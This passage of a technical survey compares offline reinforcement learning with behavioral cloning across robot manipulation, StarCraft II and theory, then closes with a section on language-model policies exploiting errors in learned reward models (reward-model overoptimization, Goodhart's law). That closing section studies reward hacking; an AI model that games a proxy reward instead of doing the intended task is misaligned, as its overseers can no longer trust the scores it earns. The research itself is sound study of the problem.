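| Recurrent cloning, 2021 | 100 | 96 | 77 |
| BCQ, 2021 | 93 | 77 | 17 |
| SERNF, cloning only | 79 | 96 | 61 |
| SERNF, with TD3+BC | 91 | 96 | 68 |
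| RoMAN-Flow, cloning only | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| RoMAN-Flow, with IQL | 100 | 96 | 85 |

The 2021 figures are for the best checkpoints from three runs, with 50 attempts per test. The 2026 figures come from four runs, each tested at a fixed checkpoint from 100 fixed starting positions, but the paper doesn't explain how that checkpoint was chosen. Unlike the 2021 policies, the 2026 policies received no readings from the robot's joints or gripper. These differences in protocol could explain a gap of a few points between the years, but not the gap between BCQ's 17% and RoMAN-Flow's 85%.

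Most of that improvement doesn't depend on rewards, since RoMAN-Flow's clone alone reaches 80%. Reinforcement learning added 5 points on Square, with a standard deviation of 3 across runs, and nothing on the two easier tasks. Some of those 5 points may come from longer training rather than the critic, because the reinforcement learning phase adds 50,000 training steps to the 30,000 steps of cloning, and the comparison includes no clone trained for the extra steps. The policy's size mattered about as much as reinforcement learning. Versions with 34 to 466 million parameters succeeded on 77% or 78% of Square attempts, and only the version with 686 million reached 85%. A distilled version, which generates a chunk of actions in one pass instead of one at a time, succeeded on 80%.

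RoMAN-Flow improved more outside robomimic. On four tasks with a physical arm and a dexterous hand, where objects sometimes started outside the area the demonstrations covered, the average success rate rose from 57.3% to 81.5%. Wang and colleagues did not report results on Transport or Tool Hang, the two tasks where BCQ's success rates had been closest to zero.

### StarCraft II: a million human games

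Robomimic's human datasets contain only a few hundred demonstrations per task. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on about 1.4 million recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The games come from players ranked in the top 22% and total more than 30 years of play. Each game ends with a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions.

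All the agents start from cloning. The network takes as input the rating of the player it is copying, and the researchers set this input to the highest rating during play. A second clone trains further on 21,836 winning records by very highly rated players.

The *offline actor-critic* agent improves the first clone with a value function V that predicts the outcome of the game from the current state. V describes the human players, and the researchers keep it fixed. For each recorded action, the policy follows the gradient

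ρ · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] · ∇ log π(a|s), with ρ = min(1, π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)),

where the clone stands in for π_β. An action after which the player's prospects improved becomes more likely. Unlike in AWR, one after which they worsened becomes less likely. The factor ρ weakens this push once the policy takes the action less often than people did, which keeps it from running far from the data. Since V scores states and not actions, the critic never has to judge a move that no one made. The *emphatic* version reweights the updates to guard further against divergence.

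Another agent, based on the planning program MuZero, clones the players while learning a value function and a model of how the game develops. During play it samples about 20 possible actions and searches ahead with the model.

The researchers rated every agent with *Elo*, the chess rating system, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games. The game's own strong computer opponent has a fixed rating of 1000.

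| Agent | Elo | Wins against the built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| MuZero without search | 1425 | 92% |
| Cloning, further trained on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1563 | 97% |
| MuZero with search during play | 1578 | 95% |

The best offline agent should beat the plain clone in about 76% of games, but the further-trained clone in only about 63%. The paper's headline 90% win rate is against an older clone from 2019, which the new plain clone would beat in about three out of four games. AlphaStar's final 2019 version, which also learned by playing online, has a rating of 2968.

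The only methods that succeeded evaluated the human players once and improved on them once, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' work on one-step improvement would suggest. When Mathieu and colleagues let the critic follow the changing policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted from the data. When they trained MuZero on the results of its own search, the policy collapsed onto a few actions with overestimated values. Offline Q-learning never won a game against the built-in opponent. BCQ and three related methods won 83% or 84% of their games, and neither they nor AWR beat cloning. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed the adjustments these methods needed. They ran each configuration only once and tuned it with games against the built-in opponent, so small differences are uncertain here too.

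Mathieu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to coverage, because a value function over states has much less to learn than one over 10²⁶ actions per state. They also argue that winning is a poor sign that the moves were good, since the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. Selecting better players did not solve the problem by itself, because it left far fewer examples to learn from. A clone trained only on games by players rated above 6000 won 65% of its games against the built-in opponent, compared with 84% for one trained on all the games. Training on all the games and then on the best ones worked better than either.

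Recurrent memory helped a lot in robomimic but hurt in StarCraft, even though StarCraft players must remember what their scouts have seen. Cloning with a recurrent network won 70% of its games, compared with 84% without memory. A transformer, which can look back over earlier observations, won 85% and reached 89% only after twice as much training. The main agents therefore have no memory.

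## The test by Kumar and colleagues of when offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

The robomimic study came down on the side of cloning, but D4RL's mazes had favored offline reinforcement learning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, tried to work out which features of a task and a dataset decide the matter. They derived guarantees for both approaches and then ran CQL against cloning on mazes, robot arms, a simulated hand and Atari games. The version in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the title *Should I Run Offline Reinforcement Learning or Behavioral Cloning?*

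### Coverage and bounded returns

The theory covers problems with a finite list of states and actions. Let d*(s,a) be the share of its time that the best policy, π*, spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the dataset's transitions that show the same pair. The *concentrability coefficient* C* is the smallest number for which

d*(s,a) ≤ C* · μ(s,a)

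holds for every state and action. If the best policy spends 2% of its time on a certain grasp and that grasp makes up 1% of the data, C* is at least 2. If the data lack the grasp altogether, C* is infinite. C* equals 1 only if the two distributions match exactly, as they do when π* itself collected the data.

C* rises slowly as data get worse. Suppose a share x of the transitions comes from useless behavior that never overlaps with π*, and the rest comes from π*. Then C* = 1/(1 − x). If one transition in a hundred is useless, C* is about 1.01. It is 1.1 at one in eleven and 2 at one in two.

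Kumar and colleagues also assume that no trajectory has a discounted return above 1. The can task meets this condition, as does any task that gives a single reward of 1 for success. A policy's return can then be at most 1 below that of π*. The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Two guarantees

The clone in the analysis copies the recorded frequencies of actions in every recorded state and acts at random everywhere else. Its expected loss is at most about

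(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N,

where |S| is the number of states and N the number of transitions. This formula and the ones below leave out logarithmic factors and most constants.

The term (C* − 1)H/2 accounts for the loss from copying imperfect behavior. C* − 1 bounds the probability that the demonstrator departs from π* at each step, H is the effective number of steps, and the analysis allows each departure to lose up to the whole return. More data cannot shrink this term, because a perfect copy of a flawed demonstrator has the same flaws. At H = 100, the term is 0.5 when C* = 1.01 and 5 when C* = 1.1. The second value exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative in that case.

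The term |S|H/N is the loss in return from states missing from the data. If a state makes up a share p of the data, a dataset of N transitions lacks it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and p(1 − p)ᴺ is at most about 4/(9N). Summing this bound over all states and the effective number of steps gives the |S|H/N term.

For offline reinforcement learning, Kumar and colleagues analyze a pessimistic algorithm. It computes Q-values from the transition frequencies in the dataset, as tabular BCQ does, but subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair:

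b(s,a) = √(V/n) + √(r/n) + 1/n.

n is the number of times the pair appears in the data, V is the variance of the estimated value of the next state, and r is the average recorded reward. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 1, so that r = 0 and V = 0.25. The penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if the pair appears four times and about 0.03 if it appears 400 times.

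With high probability, these penalties keep every estimated value at or below the true value of the learned policy. It follows that the policy's loss is at most about twice the sum of the penalties along the path of π*. The learner therefore needs data where the best policy goes, and bad data elsewhere do little harm except by taking up room. The resulting bound is

√(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N.

C* now multiplies quantities that shrink as N grows, so more data can make up for worse data. For 1,000 states and H = 100, with all omitted factors set to 1, the bounds are:

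| C* | Cloning, 1 million transitions | Offline RL, 1 million | Cloning, 100 million | Offline RL, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.44 | 5.0 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.65 | 50 | 0.047 |

With a million transitions, the bounds cross at a C* of about 1.006, or about one useless transition in 160. But these are upper bounds on the loss, so the method with the larger bound isn't necessarily worse. If the demonstrator departs from π* only by taking harmless detours, a clone that copies them loses almost nothing, however large its bound in the table.

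### Perfect demonstrations

When C* = 1, offline reinforcement learning cannot improve on cloning's worst-case loss by more than logarithmic factors. Kumar and colleagues adapt a proof from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to show that for any offline learner there is a task, with a deterministic expert and returns of at most 1, on which the expected loss is at least of order |S|H/N. Cloning matches this bound up to those factors. All of cloning's loss comes from states missing from the data, and rewards from other states do not help in those states unless the learner can generalize.

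Kumar and colleagues conclude that the two approaches do equally poorly in this worst case, but their bounds differ. At C* = 1, the bound for offline reinforcement learning contains a square root that the cloning bound lacks, so it is about four times as large with a million transitions in the table and about 33 times as large with 100 million.

### Conditions that favor offline reinforcement learning

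Real demonstrations seldom have a C* of exactly 1, even if the demonstrator is excellent. A robot may start its task in positions that the demonstrator seldom used, so d* and μ differ even though every recorded action was right. The cloning bound overstates the harm in this case, because copying the expert's recorded actions is still correct in the states where they were recorded. Cloning has difficulty in states that are common from those starting positions but rare in the data.

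Another condition is how much precision the task requires. An arm far from the can may approach it along many paths and still succeed, but a small error as its fingers close can make it drop the can. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if it has a large set of good actions, each with a value within ε/H of the best one, and every other action is worse by a clear margin. In such a state, a learner that uses rewards can quickly settle on one of the good actions, while a clone keeps reproducing the demonstrator's mixture of good and bad ones. Walking along a cliff edge is the opposite case, since one wrong step anywhere ends the attempt.

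Their formal result assumes that critical states take up at most 1/H of any policy's time, or about one step per attempt. Under this assumption, a policy-constraint method loses no more than cloning, up to constants. In the proof, the method's chance of picking a bad action in a non-critical state falls exponentially with the number of recorded visits, while the clone's chance falls only as 1/N.

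The theorem assumes that the dataset contains every action in every state at least n₀ times, including the bad actions. The full version in the appendix also requires C* ≤ 1 + 1/N, which allows only about one non-optimal transition in the whole dataset. Demonstrations seem unlikely to satisfy both conditions, so the theorem gives little support to the idea of critical states, though the idea is plausible.

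Noisy data can also help if they cover the right situations. Kumar and colleagues fix a threshold b and require that any state-action pair on which π* spends at least b/H of its time make up at least a fraction b of the data. The data may therefore have to show rare but necessary steps far more often than the best policy takes them. An operator who sometimes bumps the can and then recovers provides such examples, as does a running robot, whose gait keeps returning to the same states. A clone trained only on clean demonstrations may drift away from them and have no examples to copy, whereas an offline learner with noisy data has examples of where bad moves lead.

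Under this condition the pessimistic learner's loss is at most about

√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*|S|/N.

Kumar and colleagues set b to √H/N and get a loss that grows as √H, whereas the loss they give for cloning the same amount of expert data grows in proportion to H. The comparison fails because, with that b, the term H/(bN) equals √H, which is 10 at H = 100 no matter how much data there is. That is ten times the largest possible loss, while cloning's |S|H/N on perfect data shrinks toward zero as N grows. The case for offline reinforcement learning on noisy data therefore depends on the experiments.

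### Several steps of improvement

Cloning can also use rewards. *Filtered cloning* trains only on the trajectories with the highest returns, which lowers C* if the discarded ones were bad. But if it keeps only a tenth of the transitions, the missing-state term becomes ten times as large.

One-step improvement, the method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, uses all the data but misses choices that help only once a later choice improves, like approaching the can from the left in the earlier example. A task with a chain of such choices may need one round of improvement for each.

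Kumar and colleagues prove a general version in which each round applies the advantage-weighted regression update, with its normalizing factor Z(s). The gain of k rounds over one is at least proportional to the sum of the average log Z over the rounds, minus an error of about √(C*H/N). Log Z is 0 when all actions in a state are equally good, and it is large when the policy gives little probability to an action with a high advantage. In the gripper example with a reward of 10, log Z was 0.06 at β = 1 and 2.26 at β = 0.2. Several rounds therefore help when the behavior policy was poor but its data contain the pieces of a good one, which is when stitching helps. Returns cannot exceed 1, so log Z must eventually shrink and the gains must stop.

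The error term in this theorem does not grow with k, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues argued that each round exploits the errors of the one before. Kumar and colleagues assume a tabular setting with adequate coverage, where pessimism limits those errors. AlphaStar Unplugged's agents had neither a tabular setting nor adequate coverage, and they got worse when their critic followed the changing policy.

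### Gridworlds

The first experiments used 10 × 10 grids, small enough to run the algorithms in the theory. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing once it has stepped into lava, and it moves in an unintended direction 10% of the time. One map has a single critical state, a hole in a wall beside lava. Another has three such holes. The third map is a cliff walk, where every state is critical.

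Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. When the same policy collected its data from different starting points, a pessimistic learner and a policy-constraint learner both did much better than cloning, and one-step improvement fell between them and cloning. Kumar and colleagues then mixed increasing amounts of random data into the data for the map with three critical states, and the advantage of offline reinforcement learning over every form of cloning grew. Several steps of improvement also beat one step on the noisy data, as the theorem predicts.

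### CQL against cloning on expert data

For larger problems, all with sparse rewards, Kumar and colleagues used CQL to represent offline reinforcement learning. They tuned it without running the policy, by watching the average Q-value during training. On the simulated Adroit hand this average kept falling, which they took as a sign of overfitting, so they applied *dropout*, randomly switching off 40% of the critic's units at each update. In the mazes and Atari games it leveled off, which they took as a sign of underfitting, so they added a regularizer called DR3 that lets the critic use more of its capacity. For cloning, they reported the checkpoint that did best in simulator tests, which gave it an advantage over CQL.

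The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. The datasets contain only expert behavior. In the "varied starts" rows, a scripted expert walked to the goal from random places in the maze, while every test began at the default place.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Ant, medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
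| Ant, large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Arm: move an object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Arm: close a drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: open drawer, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Hand: hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Hand: door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Hand: pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Hand: carry the ball | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

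Without tuning, CQL beat cloning on one of the eleven tasks, by less than three points. Tuned CQL beat cloning on eight, but several of these leads are within the noise. In the large maze with varied starts, it scored 5.1% with an uncertainty of 6.9 points, and its leads on the pen, the hammer and the medium maze with a fixed start are also smaller than the uncertainties. Its clear wins were on the robot arm tasks. Cloning won on the door and in the large maze with a fixed start, where CQL never reached the goal.

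The maze results fit the prediction that varied starting points favor offline reinforcement learning, since CQL gained 11 points in the medium maze while cloning barely changed. However, the scripted expert covered more of the maze than the tests required, and a robot that must start somewhere the demonstrator never went faces a harder problem.

The paper's theory analyzes a learner that counts transitions and its main experiments use CQL, so they don't show how BCQ, TD3+BC or IQL would have done on the same data. Mandlekar and colleagues had found CQL to be the weakest method on most of their human demonstrations, and Kumar and colleagues did not run their tuning procedure on those datasets. Wu and colleagues had concluded that the critic's average value was a poor guide to choosing settings, but Kumar and colleagues relied on that value's trend over training instead of its size.

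### Noisy data against expert data

The strongest results come from changing the data. For each of the three arm tasks, the researchers recorded 5,000 attempts by a scripted expert and discarded failures, so every expert demonstration succeeds. They also recorded 5,000 attempts by a noisy version of the script, which managed the drawers 40% to 50% of the time and grasped the object 70% of the time. A reward of 1 marked the attempts that opened the right drawer and grasped the object inside. Success rates in percent were:

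| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close a drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

Switching from cloning to CQL on the same expert data added 9 to 32 points, and then switching from expert to noisy data added another 41 to 62. The robomimic study left open whether its critics did badly because the data lacked varied failures. Here, the noisy script failed in many ways and at many stages, and its data made the critic useful.

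The conclusion is limited because the table has no clone trained on the noisy data, which is needed to separate the benefit of varied data from the benefit of rewards. The cloning baseline also looks weak. The scripted expert always succeeds, but a clone trained on 5,000 of its demonstrations succeeds at most a third of the time. Kumar and colleagues tuned the clone's network and regularization but did not report a version with memory, which had helped cloning in the robomimic study.

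For seven Atari games, the expert data were the last million transitions an online learner collected over 50 million steps. The noisy data combined half a million of these with half a million from the first five million steps, when the learner still played badly. The table gives scores normalized so that 100 is the level of a reference player.

| Game | Cloning, expert | Tuned CQL, expert | One-step, noisy | CQL, noisy |
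|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 41 | 80 | 30 | 158 |
| Breakout | 76 | 95 | 26 | 87 |
| Enduro | 79 | 127 | 69 | 149 |
| Pong | 110 | 106 | 100 | 94 |
| Q*bert | 121 | 99 | 106 | 89 |
| Seaquest | 63 | 85 | 23 | 125 |
| Space Invaders | 41 | 54 | 31 | 64 |
| Average | 76 | 92 | 55 | 109 |

On average, noise again helped CQL, and CQL with noisy data beat cloning with expert data. Cloning still won on Pong and Q*bert, where it already played above the reference level. One-step improvement did far worse than CQL on five games, although Kumar and colleagues tuned it by playing the games. They used a single temperature for all seven games and suspected that the method needed a different temperature in each state.

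Kumar and colleagues suggest an easy way to obtain noisy data: train a clone, run it, and save all its attempts, including the failures. They then train offline reinforcement learning on those attempts and the demonstrations together. This is sensible advice for a robot that can fail safely, but it gives up the premise of purely offline learning because it requires running an imperfect policy.

### The horizon in later theory

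Part of the argument for offline reinforcement learning was that cloning suffers on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the length of a task matters less than researchers had thought. They study cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert is at most

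8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among, which must include the expert's. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.70 for 200 demonstrations and 0.07 for 2,000, whether each lasts 100 steps or 1,000.

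Foster and colleagues compare the clone with the expert over whole trajectories, whereas earlier analyses compared them step by step. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. The demonstrations show the expert in control. The loss is at most R times the chance of disagreement. Training on demonstrations reduces that chance at a rate that depends on the number of candidate policies, and not directly on the length of the task.

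The number of candidate policies does grow with length if the policy uses separate parameters at every step. The bound then gains a factor of H, and asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, can help. Nearly all practical policies use one network for every step, and for those Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method, with or without such corrections, can improve on log-loss cloning in general. When every step carries its own reward, so that R equals H, the clone's shortfall in reward grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. They also trained clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player on tasks of different lengths. With rewards rescaled to remove the effect of length, the shortfall stayed constant on the walker and shrank slightly on the Atari game.

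These results fit the missing-state term of Kumar and colleagues better than they first appear to. Their N counts transitions, so if each of n demonstrations lasts H steps, then N = nH and |S|H/N = |S|/n, and the horizon cancels there as well. The horizon remains in their cloning bound only through the term (C* − 1)H/2, which is the loss from copying a flawed demonstrator. Foster and colleagues do not address that term, because they compare the clone with the expert it copied, who may be flawed, rather than with the best policy. A long task is therefore a reason to prefer offline reinforcement learning only if the demonstrations contain mistakes that lower the return and can be identified from the rewards.

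Human operators also vary from one attempt to the next, and the guarantee for such experts is weaker. Its main term shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the only reward is for success, this term still does not depend on the length of the task.

The guarantees also assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitation without that assumption, using methods that derive a policy from learned rewards or values. Exact agreement is especially hard to achieve for a robot arm, because a clone will almost never output exactly the operator's seven numbers. The 2025 analysis of continuous actions from the first section showed that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

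### Tests on robots since 2025

Later work found a practical problem with Kumar and colleagues' advice to add imperfect data. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) combined expert demonstrations with recordings that are easier to collect, such as undirected play and failed attempts. They gave every expert transition a reward of 1 and every other transition 0, to encourage the learner to return to situations the expert knew. This did not work well with IDQL, which picks the best of several actions from a diffusion model. Because continuous states almost never recur, a learner may fail to join two recorded paths even where they pass close to each other.

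They concluded that the critic's values were reasonable near the data but the diffusion model was too narrow to propose the action that would connect the paths. They widened its proposals by adding a penalty that makes its output change smoothly from state to state and by borrowing actions from nearby states. They report that the resulting method, RISE, succeeds from a much wider range of starting positions, in simulation and on a physical furniture-assembly task. Wider proposals can include out-of-distribution actions, so the method depends on the critic being accurate near the data.

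Cloning remains hard to beat on datasets of mostly expert demonstrations. In *MAC-v2*, Park and Levine (2026) tested offline methods that learn from camera images. Their method trains a model of how the scene changes, uses it to predict more than 100 steps ahead, and picks the best of several action sequences from a flow-based clone. They report that it was the only reinforcement learning method in the comparison to match or exceed cloning on every robomimic task they tried. On LIBERO-10, another set of manipulation tasks with mostly expert data, they describe it only as competitive with strong imitation methods.

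In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared filtered cloning with the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that generates actions to match a requested return. On robomimic and on D4RL's locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, discarding the low-return trajectories and cloning the rest did as well as the Decision Transformer or better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method fails to beat cloning, the textbook suggests that the dataset may lack the information needed for improvement or that the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

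## Exploiting a learned critic and exploiting a learned reward model

When an offline learner does worse than cloning, a likely cause is that the actor has learned to exploit its critic's errors. People exploit measures outside machine learning in the same way. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Exam results normally reflect how well students know a subject, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their results without improving their knowledge.

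Offline RL trains a policy to score highly on a critic's estimate of the return. Developers of language models face a similar problem with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. They also train a policy to score highly on a learned estimate while trying to keep it close to where it started.

### Maximizing an estimate selects its errors

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and the error in that estimate averages 1.54. With 1,000 actions, the average error is 3.24. The chosen action is no better than the others, but its estimate is higher on average when the learner compares more candidates.

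If the actions also differ in true value, the search finds some real improvement. Suppose the true values also have a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten estimates is then on average 2.18 above the mean, and half of that, 1.09, is real. The best of 1,000 is 4.58 above the mean, of which 2.29 is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent normal errors, the real share of the gain is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. With this kind of noise, further optimization widens the gap between the estimated and true values of the chosen action, but its true value keeps improving on average.

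Uneven noise in the critic's estimates can lead the learner to choose a poor action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that, in a choice among several options, a poor option with few samples can look best by chance even if the data cover a good option thoroughly. Suppose the critic correctly values a well-recorded action at 1, while ten rarely recorded actions are worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of the ten then looks better than the good action 82% of the time. If a pessimistic learner subtracts 2 from each of the ten uncertain estimates, the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 1.3%.

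Limiting a policy's KL divergence also limits how much error it can select. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a bound that covers this case. If scores are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from one that ignores the scores can raise its average score by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-10 selection has a divergence of 1.40 nats, which gives a bound of 1.67σ, and the actual increase is 1.54σ. For best-of-1,000, the divergence is 5.91 nats, the bound is 3.44σ, and the actual increase is 3.24σ.

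### Backups compound the bias

A critic trained by bootstrapping makes this selection again at every step. Suppose that choosing the next action adds a bias b to the value in the target. If the critic's estimate at the next state is already too high by e, its estimate at the current state becomes too high by γ(e + b). Starting from no error, the bias after k backups is

γb(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the overestimate is 0.10 after one backup, 0.95 after ten and 6.3 after a hundred, and it approaches 9.9, while the true return in the can task never exceeds 1. Small individual errors can cause this, since picking the best of ten estimates with a standard deviation of 0.065 gives a bias of 0.1. With the same b, the limit is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999, the discount that helped ReBRAC in the ant mazes.

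A bias that was the same for every action in every state would do no harm, because it would not change the ranking of actions. But the errors tend to be largest for actions that the data covers poorly, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so paths through those actions look best. The diverging value estimates of the DDPG learner in the BCQ experiments fit this explanation.

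### A gold model in place of people

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward itself is a learned estimate. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, but there is no formula for rewarding helpfulness.

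Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model R on their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(y′)))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, usually through PPO. Alternatively, a program samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

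*Overoptimization* occurs when the learned score keeps rising while people's preference for the responses falls. Measuring this directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

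The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The initial policy scores 0 by definition. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly overoptimization cancels that gain. The researchers fitted both separately for each method and proxy size. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the initial policy.

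The square root makes d behave like an ordinary distance. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so d grows in proportion to the shift.

The table works through the best-of-n formula with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
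| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. It would return to zero at twice that distance, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. This sampling requirement makes best-of-n impractical long before it can do much damage, but it does not limit RL.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it at 60,000. They chose the RL formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted best.

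### What changed the curve

Overoptimization was weaker with larger proxies. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For RL, a single α fitted all sizes and only β changed. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, while training for four passes over the same data changed nothing.

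A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The researchers had expected a stronger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but they tested only two policy sizes.

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak gold score.

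"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in most of its RL runs. Adding one raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty's effect on gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. The paper cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows its drift from the initial policy even without an explicit penalty.

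In BRAC and TD3+BC, the actor's choices enter the critic's targets, so a penalty that keeps the actor near the data also keeps the critic more accurate. A reward model, by contrast, stays fixed while the policy trains, so a penalty cannot improve it. The closest offline counterparts are methods such as one-step improvement, which finish training the critic before they train the policy.

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law. In *regressional* Goodhart, the optimizer selects noise along with quality, as in the equal-variance example above. This lowers the gain per unit of distance, and so α, but it cannot make the gold score fall. In *extremal* Goodhart, to which they attribute most of β, optimization takes the policy into regions where the proxy's learned pattern no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training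 comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### How far the data allow the policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, responses have independent normal rewards and the learner sees M comparisons. No policy can then gain more than

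σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the initial policy and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt help more with others. Up to a constant factor, some choice of comparisons achieves this gain.

The two terms in the minimum play the same roles as constraint strength and coverage in offline RL. When K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused, and when K is larger, the data cannot reliably guide the extra movement. The right distance therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify about 4.6 more nats.

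To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached with best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and the two logarithmic curves differed clearly only for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. The √(ln M) fit also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The experiments reweighted or selected sampled responses and did not train a policy by RL, the setting in which Gao and colleagues saw the larger divergences.

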